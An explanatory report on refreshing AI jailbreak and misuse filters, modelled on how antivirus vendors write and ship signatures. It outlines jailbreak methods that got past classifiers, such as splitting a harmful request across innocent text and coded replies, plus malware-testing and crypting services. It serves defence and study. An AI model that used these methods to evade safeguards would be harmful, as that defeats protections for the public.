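# Antivirus updates and threat sharing as a precedent for refreshing AI jailbreak and misuse filters

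## What antivirus scanners and language-model filters do

Antivirus software searches a computer's files and running programs for malicious code and stops what it finds. Language-model filters similarly check what users ask AI services, such as chatbots and coding assistants, and what the model answers. They block exchanges that could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or making a biological weapon. Attackers study both kinds of defence and change their methods to get past them, so neither works for long without updates. Antivirus vendors have dealt with this problem for almost four decades and have developed routines for it. AI developers have dealt with it for only a few years and may be able to copy some of those routines.

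### How a scanner handles a file

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program covertly inserted into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's system. A virus copies itself into other programs or documents and often starts to act when a user opens one. A worm spreads from machine to machine by itself. A Trojan horse does not copy itself, but looks harmless while hiding a malicious purpose. By 2013 these categories had lost much of their practical use, because many attacks combined them. Customisation had become the bigger problem, because attackers could buy toolkits that produced a new variant for each victim, and a defence that looks for known malware has trouble detecting a file that nobody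 has seen before.

Antivirus software normally checks a file when it arrives and again when someone opens or runs it. This is called on-access scanning. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, scans files as programs open and close them, according to *Understanding Defender AV Scans* by Eric Lawrence (2026), who works on Defender. Compressed archives are an exception because unpacking them takes time and may require a password. Defender scans the files inside when someone extracts them.

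The basic check compares the file with a list of signatures. A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack, such as a distinctive string of bytes or a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Signatures work well on malware that the vendor has already analysed, but a modern scanner needs further checks for anything else. Microsoft's documentation describes several that Defender uses. Small machine-learning models on the computer classify the file within milliseconds. Heuristic rules look for traits that the file shares with known malware. An emulator runs the code in a simulated environment, which exposes malware that hides its real contents until it starts.

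If the file is still unfamiliar, Defender sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers. Larger models there examine it, and Defender can hold a suspicious file for the few seconds this takes. Defender keeps monitoring the program after it starts, because some malware can be detected only by what it does.

When the scanner finds malware in a file, it tries to remove the malicious code and restore the original. If this fails, as it often does, the scanner deletes the file or moves it into quarantine, an isolated store where it cannot run.

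### How a filtered model handles a request

Most people use language models over the internet. They send text to the developer's servers, where the model generates a reply, and the developer can check the exchange at several points. The main tool for these checks is a classifier, a trained model that scores a text as harmful or harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several leading AI developers exchange safety information, describes a very simple version in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The developer asks an ordinary language model whether a text contains harmful content and uses the yes or no as the verdict. Developers also train dedicated classifiers, which cost less to run on large volumes of traffic.

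When a user asks a language model for help breaking into a hospital's network, an input classifier scores the request first and can block it before the model replies. If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse, because developers train models on examples of refusals and reward them for declining harmful tasks. If the model starts to comply, an output classifier scores the reply as the model generates it and can cut it off partway.

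The last check is a later review of stored logs, because some misuse can't be seen in any one exchange, for example when a user divides a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade publication, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks and this kind of misuse. Such logs also contain many private conversations, a drawback that the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. When a check finds a problem, the developer can block the reply, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, alert the police.

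OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same layers around the company's Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection. In practice, developers merge some of the steps. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers could exploit a gap between the separate input and output classifiers in Anthropic's earlier design. They could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question.

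Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the request. Red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size, because two bypasses are few and the designs guarded different Claude models.

The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to an expensive one. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but goes unnoticed by the user. Defender divides work between the customer's computer and Microsoft's servers on the same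 principle.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses such a cascade against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Traffic that the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the traffic is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable model then replies to the blocked user.

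A filter of this kind is a layer around the model that a developer can remove. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* presented one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machine without a filter.

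### Jailbreaks, false positives and drift

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to get past its safeguards. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request when a user makes it directly but comply when the user rewords it or breaks it into steps. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues tested for these with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-teamers found one technique that got past the exchange classifier and drew answers to all eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Finding it took 100 hours, but whoever finds such a technique can share it, so others don't have to repeat the search.

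Scanners and filters also produce false positives, which are harmless files or requests blocked by mistake, such as a question to Fable 5 about the meaning of a blood test. Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the same knowledge can serve a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon, and a classifier cannot easily tell them apart. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on average, under 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards. Two months later, the company rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

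Drift is the decline in a detector's accuracy as attacks change after it was built. For example, Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers held up well through thousands of hours of red-teaming, but further testing then found new attacks, the scattered requests and coded replies, that got past the same classifiers.

### The update loop

Antivirus teams and language-model filter teams respond to changing attacks with the same cycle. Someone captures a sample, meaning one instance of an attack. Analysts work out how it got through, then write, test and ship a detection for it. Attackers then notice that their method has stopped working and look for another.

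With antivirus software, a customer finds a suspicious file that the scanner missed and sends it to the vendor. The vendor writes a signature, and administrators at the customer's organisation test the update and distribute it to their machines. Souppaya and Scarfone note that one vendor may have a signature several hours before another, and suggest that organisations run different products on different mail servers partly for that reason. An attacker with a toolkit may only need to generate another variant in response.

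A jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 led to an unusually public example of this cycle for language models. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model on June 12, three days after its launch. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It judged the jailbreak minor but still trained a new classifier against it. Access returned on July 1.

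Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure does not show how well the classifier would block variations on that technique, and Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. The nearly three weeks without access do not show how fast a developer can update a filter, because the company was also waiting for the government to lift its controls.

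Developers have begun to organise this work as an ongoing operation. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that its current safeguards still stop them, and runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. The Frontier Model Forum warns that retraining models on newly found attacks can become a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" and may still miss novel attacks.

In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), six engineers at the network and security company Cisco, liken language-model protection to malware protection. They argue that nobody knows how to prevent every new attack in either field, so a defender can only reduce the risk, through several layers of defence, close monitoring and quick response. It follows that a team should spend less effort on building the best possible detector at one moment and more on being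 able to change it quickly. They built their own update system on that principle, with tools borrowed from malware analysis.

Cisco sells security products and has an interest in presenting AI protection as a familiar kind of problem. But Swanda and colleagues also say they think the comparison with antivirus is limited, because attackers adapt and generative AI is nondeterministic. Malware authors adapt too, so the first reason is hardly a difference, but the second is. The same prompt can produce different replies, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try, and a single test of a new detection proves less than it would for a file.

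How much of the antivirus routine can be applied to language-model filters depends largely on five parts of the work, and the two fields have different starting points in each.

| Part of the work | Antivirus | Language-model filters |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Signatures for the same threat can arrive hours apart from different vendors | Anthropic spent weeks on classifier updates in summer 2026; simple text rules need no retraining |
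| Generalisation | Signatures catch known malware; heuristics, emulation and behaviour monitoring catch some that is new | Classifiers cope with variation better than fixed patterns do, but often miss new kinds of attack |
| Release testing | Administrators test an update before it reaches an organisation's machines | Developers rerun old jailbreaks and measure how much ordinary traffic the filter blocks |
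| Visibility | The scanner runs on the customer's machine and can send unfamiliar files to the vendor | Requests pass through the developer's own servers, except with open-weight models |
| Sharing | Customers submit samples to vendors, and vendors exchange them with competitors | By June 2026 Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks |

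## How antivirus vendors write and ship a signature

When an antivirus vendor receives a new malicious file, it has to find a pattern that identifies the file and deliver that pattern to its customers. Until the mid-1990s, human experts did most of this work. IBM, which then sold an antivirus program, tried to automate all of it. *Blueprint for a computer immune system* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) describes each stage of the company's prototype.

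### From captured file to protected computer

The vendor first needs a copy of the file. In IBM's design, the scanner on a customer's computer captured anything that looked like an unknown virus, encrypted it and sent it to an administrator at the customer's organisation. The administrator could check it for confidential data before passing it on to IBM, or let the system forward everything automatically. Security firms also collect malware themselves. Arbor Networks, for example, built a collection using decoy machines, mailboxes set up to attract spam and programs that visited websites looking for malicious downloads. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008), a University of Michigan study, used that collection.

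The vendor then checks whether its newest signatures already detect the file. This saves a lot of work during an outbreak, when many customers send in the same malware and some have outdated signatures.

Many malicious files arrive packed, meaning that a tool called a packer has compressed or encrypted the real code and added a short routine that restores it when the program runs. If the vendor takes its pattern from the packed bytes, the same malware packed differently may go undetected, so an analyst or an automatic unpacking engine restores the code first. Unpacking often fails. AV-TEST (2006), a German institute that tests antivirus products, reported that nearly all products had unpacking engines but these had many flaws and struggled to keep up with new packers.

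The vendor then chooses a pattern, which should appear in every copy of the malware and almost never in harmless programs. Kephart and colleagues took their patterns from a virus's machine instructions and ignored its data, such as text and stored numbers, because data varies more between copies.

The vendor tests the pattern on its malware samples and then on a collection of clean files. IBM's collection held about 20,000 ordinary programs. If the pattern matches a clean file, the update could block legitimate software. By 1997, this kind of mistake had led to at least one lawsuit against a major vendor.

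If the pattern passes, the vendor adds it to a data file that covers all known malware, digitally signs the file so customers' computers can confirm its origin, and puts it on download servers. Each scanner fetches the file and searches the computer again, because the malware may already be there.

Distribution can fail even when the signature is good. Andreas Marx, who ran AV-TEST's measurements, monitored 30 vendors for months. *Anti-Virus Outbreak Response Testing and Impact* (Marx, 2004) describes download servers that customers could not reach and updates that reached some of a vendor's servers late. As a result, some customers remained unprotected after the vendor released a fix.

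### Hashes, byte strings and YARA rules

A vendor can write a signature narrowly or broadly. Suppose it wants to detect an invented, harmless Windows program called Kettle. Every copy contains a label such as KETTLE-07-READY, but the two-digit number varies between copies.

The narrowest signature is a hash of the whole file. A scanner can check it quickly and will almost never flag the wrong file. But changing a single byte produces a different hash, so the hash of copy 07 does not match copy 08.

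A byte string covers only part of the file, and wildcards allow for the parts that vary. Computers store each letter of the label as a number, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits. The string below matches the label with any two characters in the middle:

```
4B 45 54 54 4C 45 2D ?? ?? 2D 52 45 41 44 59
```

This detects every numbered copy of Kettle. It fails if the author changes READY to DONE.

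YARA is a language that malware analysts use to combine several patterns with conditions. A rule for Kettle could look like this:

```
rule Kettle
{
    strings:
        $label = { 4B 45 54 54 4C 45 2D ?? ?? 2D 52 45 41 44 59 }
        $menu  = "Choose a biscuit"
        $sound = "whistle.wav"
    condition:
        uint16(0) == 0x5A4D and filesize < 200KB and 2 of them
}
```

The first condition checks for the two bytes that begin every Windows program. The file must also be smaller than 200 kilobytes and contain at least two of the three strings. Kettle's author can no longer avoid detection by changing only the label, because the menu and the sound still match. This flexibility also makes mistakes more likely, as the last row of this table shows.

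| File | Hash of copy 07 | Byte string | YARA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, copy 07 | Match | Match | Match |
| Kettle, copy 08 | No match | Match | Match |
| Kettle with the label KETTLE-08-DONE | No match | No match | Match |
| An unrelated small tea timer with the same menu text and sound file | No match | No match | Match, a false positive |

Broad signatures also keep the list short, which makes scans faster. In a German diploma thesis, Blichmann developed a way to generate a single byte signature for a whole family of related malware. The method works with ClamAV, an open-source scanner, so an ordinary product can benefit from family analysis that would be too slow to run on a customer's computer.

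### Automating the analyst's work

In 1994, Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold of IBM published a method for choosing byte strings automatically, using statistical techniques from speech recognition. Kephart also patented this approach in *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*. A good signature is so rare in clean software that a vendor can't measure its frequency directly. A typical candidate was 16 to 24 bytes long and would probably not appear even once in IBM's collection of clean programs. Some candidates were still riskier than others, because they consisted of common fragments that could easily occur together in a program outside the collection.

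IBM's software therefore counted how often each five-byte fragment of a candidate occurred in the clean programs and combined the counts with a Markov model. Such a model assumes that each byte depends only on the few bytes before it. For a 16-byte candidate, the estimate has this general form:

P(b1…b16) ≈ P(b1…b5) × P(b6 given b2…b5) × … × P(b16 given b12…b15)

If four particular bytes occur 40 times in the clean programs and a particular fifth byte follows them twice, the factor for that fifth byte is 2/40, or 0.05. Multiplying the factors gives an estimate for the whole string, and the software picks the candidate with the lowest estimate. Kephart and colleagues found that the estimates were poor, because real code has patterns longer than five bytes. But the estimates still ranked the candidates well, which is all a vendor needs to choose a signature. They judged the results better than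 those of typical human experts, although they were assessing their own company's product.

The 1997 system made this method part of a fully automatic process. It ran a captured virus in an isolated environment full of decoy programs for it to infect. The software then compared each decoy before and after infection to find which bytes belonged to the virus and which of those stayed the same in every copy. It extracted a signature from the constant bytes, wrote instructions for removing the virus, tested both and sent them to the customer.

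Most viruses took less than two minutes to process on a computer of the time, and viruses in Microsoft Word documents took about five. Kephart and colleagues estimated that an administrator could then update 1,000 computers in under half an hour.

These times start when IBM receives the sample, so they leave out the earlier step of noticing that a file was suspicious. The system noticed about 99% of new viruses that infected program files but only 65% of those in documents. The decoys relied on the virus copying itself. A Trojan horse does not copy itself, so the method could not produce the same set of infected files to compare.

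### From updates every few months to constant look-ups

IBM wanted this speed because it expected the internet to spread viruses faster than updates could reach customers. In 1997, a new virus usually took several months to spread around the world, and customers typically received updates on a similar timescale. In the early years, vendors mailed them on floppy disks. Kephart and colleagues predicted that viruses would soon spread through email without anyone copying or opening anything, and argued that vendors would have to fully automate their response as well.

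By early 2004, vendors differed widely in how often they released updates. Marx (2004), in *Outbreak Response Times*, counted the regular updates that 20 products received over three months. McAfee released one a week, Symantec one or two, and Kaspersky about 20. Most of the others released between two and seven a week. Kaspersky soon moved to one every three hours, and a Kaspersky consultant told the trade publication Datamation that the company was seeing about 300 new viruses a week.

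The number of malicious files then grew much faster than the number of updates. Marx (2008), in *Malware vs. Anti-Malware*, reports that AV-TEST received about 333,000 unique samples in 2005 and 5.49 million in 2007, a sixteenfold increase. Over the same period, the number of updates for the products AV-TEST monitored rose by only a third, but their total size tripled. Some vendors were by then releasing updates every half hour. Marx warned that the growing signature files were slowing scans and using more memory, and suggested a central database that scanners could check online.

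Oberheide and colleagues built a system of this kind and ran it on their university's network for more than six months. A small program on each computer hashed any file a user tried to run and looked up the hash in a store of earlier results. If nobody had run the file before, the program sent it to a server with ten antivirus products and two behavioural analysers.

Few files needed this analysis. In one computer lab, users started programs about 20,500 times a day, but ran only 217 different files on average. Stored results answered about 99.8% of the look-ups, and a new file took an average of 1.3 seconds to analyse. The server also kept a copy of each file, so when a later signature detected one, administrators could find the computers that had run it.

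When customers' computers look up files on the vendor's server, the vendor can add a detection there and protect every connected customer at the next check, without waiting for each computer to download a signature file. Microsoft Defender's cloud checks work similarly. The drawbacks are that a computer can't look up a new file while offline, and customers have to share some of their files with the vendor.

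AV-TEST's *Malware* page reports more than 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs every day. This figure is rough, since AV-TEST gave the same number in July 2022. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*. Both figures are counts of files, so one piece of malware that changes its bytes for every victim can account for thousands of them.

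### How long customers waited

AV-TEST began timing vendors' responses to outbreaks in 2003. At first, its staff tried to install every product when they heard of an outbreak, but this was hectic and inaccurate. Marx replaced this method with a script that checked the vendors' servers every five minutes and saved each new update with a timestamp. After an outbreak, the testers could run the saved updates against the worm to find the first one that detected it.

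Sober.C, an email worm, appeared in Germany at about 3 a.m. on 20 December 2003. Marx tested 17 products, and none detected it without an update. BitDefender released the first update after 10 hours and 20 minutes. The median response time was just over 19 hours. Symantec took 25 hours, McAfee 49, and G Data, the slowest, almost 93.

G Data's delay came mostly from its release schedule. Its product used the scanning engines of Kaspersky and BitDefender, which had both released a signature within 12 hours, but G Data sent its ordinary customers updates only once a week. Even frequent releases did not guarantee a quick response. Panda published 40 to 50 lightly tested beta updates a day, yet its ordinary customers waited 38 hours for protection against Sober.C.

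Datamation published AV-TEST's average response times for four more worms from early 2004. Kaspersky was the fastest of 23 programs, at just under 7 hours, and the slowest took almost 30. The averages count a program that detected a worm without an update as taking zero hours, and one that still had no signature when the test ended after three days as taking 35 hours.

Vendors got faster at responding to outbreaks. In AV-TEST's 2005 round, which covered 16 large worm outbreaks, Kaspersky's average response time was under two hours and BitDefender's was between two and four, according to *Ranking Response Times for Anti-Virus Programs*, a summary posted on a computer-help forum.

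Signatures for less prominent malware could take much longer. In 2007, AV-TEST measured how long products took to detect new entries to the WildList, a list of malware that researchers had found in circulation. The average was 265 hours, or 11 days, according to a blog post by Panda Security, which did much better than average.

Oberheide and colleagues found longer delays still. They ran a year's archive of McAfee's weekly signature files against 7,220 malware samples collected over the same year to see when McAfee first detected each one. The average delay was 48 days. This figure covers only one vendor, though the abstract presents it as the time an antivirus engine needs. Because the signature files were weekly, the timing is also imprecise by up to a week. The average leaves out the 2,073 samples that none of the archived updates detected, so it understates how long customers went without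 protection.

In a separate test, ten products with up-to-date signatures scanned samples of different ages. On average, a single product detected 82% of the full year's malware but only 52% of the samples from the most recent day. All ten together detected 98% and 88%, respectively. Much of the improvement came from adding the second and third products, which suggests that vendors were often missing different files.

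Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) show in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that a scanner's verdict on a file can change over time, whereas these studies treat detection as a one-time event. The researchers used VirusTotal, a website that runs each submitted file through scanners from many vendors. They chose 14,423 files first submitted on 31 August 2018, about half of which had been flagged by at least one scanner. They then had 65 scanners recheck every file daily for over a year.

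The scanners changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. Around two-thirds of these changes were part of brief reversals, in which a scanner switched its verdict and then switched back, usually the next day. Updates to the scanners probably explain most of the changes, but in 15% of cases the scanner's version and update date had stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues could not explain these cases.

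The measured delay before detection depends on how many scanners must flag a file before the researcher counts it as detected. If one scanner's verdict is enough, 41.6% of the files switched between harmless and malicious at some point during the year. If it takes two, only 3.1% did. Six of the scanners, including BitDefender and G Data, gave almost identical verdicts over time on about 98% of the files, so detections by all six may reflect the work of one vendor. The study used VirusTotal's versions of the scanners, which can differ from those on customers' computers.

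### Calculating the cost of delay

The time between an attack's first use and the moment users are protected is the exposure window. A simple formula shows what it costs:

expected harm = attacks per hour × harm per success × (hours to see + hours to write + hours to ship)

The "hours to see" end when the vendor has a sample. The "hours to write" include testing, and the "hours to ship" end when the customer's scanner has the signature. The formula assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate, and that all of them succeed before the update and fail after it.

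Suppose 200 attacks an hour succeed against a vendor's customers and each costs $50. The vendor needs 6 hours to notice the malware, 4 to write a signature and 14 to ship it. The expected harm over those 24 hours is 200 × $50 × 24, or $240,000. If the vendor hires more analysts and halves the writing time, the harm falls to $220,000. If it instead releases updates more often and cuts shipping to one hour, the harm falls to $110,000. After that, the largest part of the delay is the six hours it takes to notice the malware.

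Speed matters even more against a worm, because each infected computer attacks others. Suppose a worm starts with 10 attacks an hour and the rate doubles every 6 hours. It makes about 1,300 attacks in the first 24 hours but about 260 in the first 12. Halving the window from 24 hours to 12 therefore prevents 80% of the attacks, which helps explain why vendors competed so hard on response times when email worms were the main threat.

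The result is very different when the attacker keeps replacing the file. Suppose the attacker switches to a new version every 4 hours and each signature detects only one version. A vendor with an 11-hour window, or even a 5-hour one, blocks nothing because each signature arrives after the attacker has switched versions. With a 3-hour window, the vendor blocks attacks in the last hour of each version's use, or a quarter of the total. To do much better, it needs signatures that also detect the next version.

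### Why faster updates stopped being enough

By 2007, attackers were replacing files this way on a large scale. Oberheide and colleagues cite the Storm worm, whose operators quickly released new variants to stay ahead of signatures, and a Microsoft survey that found more than 45,000 new variants of three common kinds of malware in the second half of 2006. Software can produce such variants by packing or encrypting the same program differently each time, which takes the attacker very little extra work.

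Criminals could also check in advance whether a new version would work. From at least 2009 until 2016, Ruslans Bondars ran Scan4you, a service that let paying customers upload malware and see which antivirus products detected it. They could then change the file and test it again before using it on anyone. Legitimate scanning sites share uploaded files with antivirus vendors, but Scan4you promised not to, so customers could test a file repeatedly without giving vendors a sample.

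The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes what some of the service's thousands of users did with it. One tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a US retailer's stores, and the retailer spent around $292 million dealing with the intrusion. The developer of Citadel, a kit for building malware, integrated Scan4you into the kit so that its users could test their files without visiting the Scan4you website. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. These figures are totals and don't measure how much of the damage antivirus software would have prevented if the criminals had been unable to test their files.

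A US court sentenced Bondars in September 2018. His partner, Jurijs Martisevs, had pleaded guilty that March, as The Hacker News (2018) reported.

Private testing lengthens the time before vendors receive a sample, which is the part of the exposure window they can do least to shorten. A file that has passed every scanner on the service starts its first real attack undetected, and vendors may not get a copy until a victim notices something wrong. However quickly they can write and ship a signature, they can't start until then. Once the signature is out, the attacker can discover it by scanning the file again and prepare a replacement.

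Similar services were still available after Scan4you closed. In May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, another site for testing malware against antivirus products, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. They also took down three related sites. The Justice Department said the seized sites supported "crypting", the use of software to disguise malware from antivirus programs, according to The Hacker News (2025). By using crypting and testing services together, a criminal could disguise a file, test it and disguise it again until no scanner on the testing site detected it.

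## How a language-model filter is updated after a new jailbreak

A filter team can block a new jailbreak in two ways. It can write a text rule, which is quick but stops only prompts with particular wording, or retrain the classifier on examples of the attack, which takes longer but also stops many reworded versions. Cisco does both for the filter it provides to business customers, and Swanda and colleagues describe the whole process, from the first report of an attack to the release of a new classifier.

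### How Cisco finds and ranks new attacks

Every night, Cisco's software searches research papers, security blogs, vulnerability databases and reports from threat-intelligence companies, and collects anything published in the past 24 hours about attacks on language models. Analysts add other sources by hand, and Cisco's own researchers contribute techniques they have found.

An antivirus vendor usually starts with a captured file, whereas Cisco often starts with a published description of a jailbreak. Cisco may therefore be able to block a technique before anyone uses it on a customer. But published sources don't cover techniques that attackers keep to themselves. Cisco has to find those in its customers' traffic, and it can see prompts only if the customer allows it.

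To decide what analysts should look at first, the software gives each item a priority score from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5 × M + S + 0.5 × E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, and M is the priority of the models or applications it affects. Cisco keeps a list of both and reviews it regularly. A leading model ranks high because attackers gain more from a successful attack on it. S is the credibility of the source. E is ease, which is higher if attackers can use the technique without special skills or much computing power. It is also higher if Cisco can easily write a rule or obtain training data for the technique. The weights add up to three, so the score is a weighted average.

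Suppose a technique with a priority of 5 affects a model with a priority of 4, comes from a source with a credibility of 2, and has an ease of 4. Its score is (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 3.7. If the technique is too new to be on Cisco's list, it gets the lowest priority by default. If that is 1, the score drops to about 2.3.

Items that score above a threshold go to an analyst, and the software archives the rest. Cisco gives unreviewed research papers low credibility because some of the attacks in them are only theoretical. A new technique that first appears in such a paper therefore loses points twice, even though it may be the kind that existing filters are least able to catch. Analysts can correct the scores and add priorities that last 30, 60 or 90 days, so the system depends on them to notice these cases.

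### Text rules first, a new classifier later

When an analyst picks an item from the queue, a language model drafts a report on it. The draft explains how the attack works, which models it affects, how often it succeeds and whether a text rule could catch it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source.

If a text rule seems suitable, the analyst writes one in YARA, a language also used for malware rules. Many jailbreaks circulate as templates, fixed texts with a gap where the user inserts a request. A rule that matches the fixed text can block the template whatever the request is. Cisco runs the new rule on its stored prompts to see what else the rule would block, then releases it to customers in stages.

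Cisco can add a rule quickly because the rule's effects are easy to predict. As with a byte signature, an attacker may get past the rule by rewriting the fixed text it matches, so Cisco uses rules mainly as a stopgap while it retrains the classifier.

Retraining requires many examples, but a new technique may come with only a few, so Cisco generates the rest. Its staff write a small program that applies the technique to a stock of harmful requests, so 2,000 requests could yield 2,000 examples of the new attack. The software can also generate whole conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Several language models and human reviewers then help label the data as harmful or harmless.

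Updating the classifier takes days to weeks. A new antivirus signature adds one pattern to a list and leaves the others unchanged, but retraining can change the classifier's verdict on prompts unrelated to the new attack. Cisco has to check for such changes before it moves customers to the new version.

Swanda and colleagues report that the system works in customers' environments, but they give no figures for how many attacks it stops or how long each update takes. Their account is a useful description of the work, but evidence that the approach succeeds has to come from elsewhere.

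### Testing whether a few examples are enough

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that developers put less effort into finding a perfect defence and more into blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well this works.

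The benchmark covers six attack strategies. Some disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it or placing it inside another task, and others lead up to it over several turns. The researchers used these strategies against three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a classifier that checked the user's input. They gave the defence a few examples of successful attacks and then tested it on new ones.

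Some of the new attacks repeated the earlier strategies unchanged, and others altered them, for example by using a different code. The altered versions represent attackers who adjust their method after a filter update.

All five defences relied on a technique that Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation, which resembles Cisco's data generation. A language model reads an example jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers generated about 1,000 variants per strategy.

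| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the input classifier on the jailbreaks, their variants and harmless prompts | Best on both the same strategies and altered versions |
| Text patterns | A language model writes and refines patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on altered versions |
| Simple classifier on embeddings | Converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and learns to separate harmful from harmless | Also lost much of its effect on altered versions |
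| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Held up better on altered versions than text patterns did |
| Added instructions | Appends a text to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack | Gained little from more variants |

After retraining with one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for altered versions. Text patterns also cut the success rate of unaltered attacks more than fifteenfold, but they were weak against altered versions, which supports Cisco's decision to treat text rules as temporary.

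The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the single examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With the full set of variants, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this result probably makes the method look better than it is. The harmless prompts in the training and test data came from the same collection, which the original classifier had most likely never seen, so retraining also taught it what harmless prompts in that collection look like.

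The models are also old and much weaker than the ones developers now protect. The attackers did not know how the defence worked, and the researchers had chosen the altered jailbreaks in advance. A real attacker can keep changing a jailbreak until it gets past the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a developer responds may design attacks with that response in mind.

Despite its name, the benchmark measures how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours the response takes. It starts after the developer has noticed a successful jailbreak, so in the formula for the exposure window it measures the quality of what the developer writes but not the time it takes to see the attack.

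### Keeping a filter up to date for months

For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on which ones worked, and the researchers used the votes to estimate how common each jailbreak was on a given day.

A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers then retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. At a setting that blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

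A detector can improve by learning from its own verdicts if jailbreaks change slowly, because last week's detector still recognises most of this week's attacks and can learn their new features. If a completely new technique appears, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for such cases. It replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with other known harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. IBM's decoy programs similarly exposed attacks by letting them act on known targets. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some new kinds that the detector missed. It also raised more false alarms, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

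The attackers in this study were people sharing jailbreaks in 2023, and Piet and colleagues assume that they were not trying to evade the detector. The results therefore show that a filter loses accuracy even when nobody is targeting it. The loss is probably faster when attackers do target it.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, used to update its commercial filter by hand. Its staff discovered an attack, labelled new data and retrained the classifier, which took between a few days and two weeks. They could handle three or four new threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largely automatic system that has done most of this work since April 2026.

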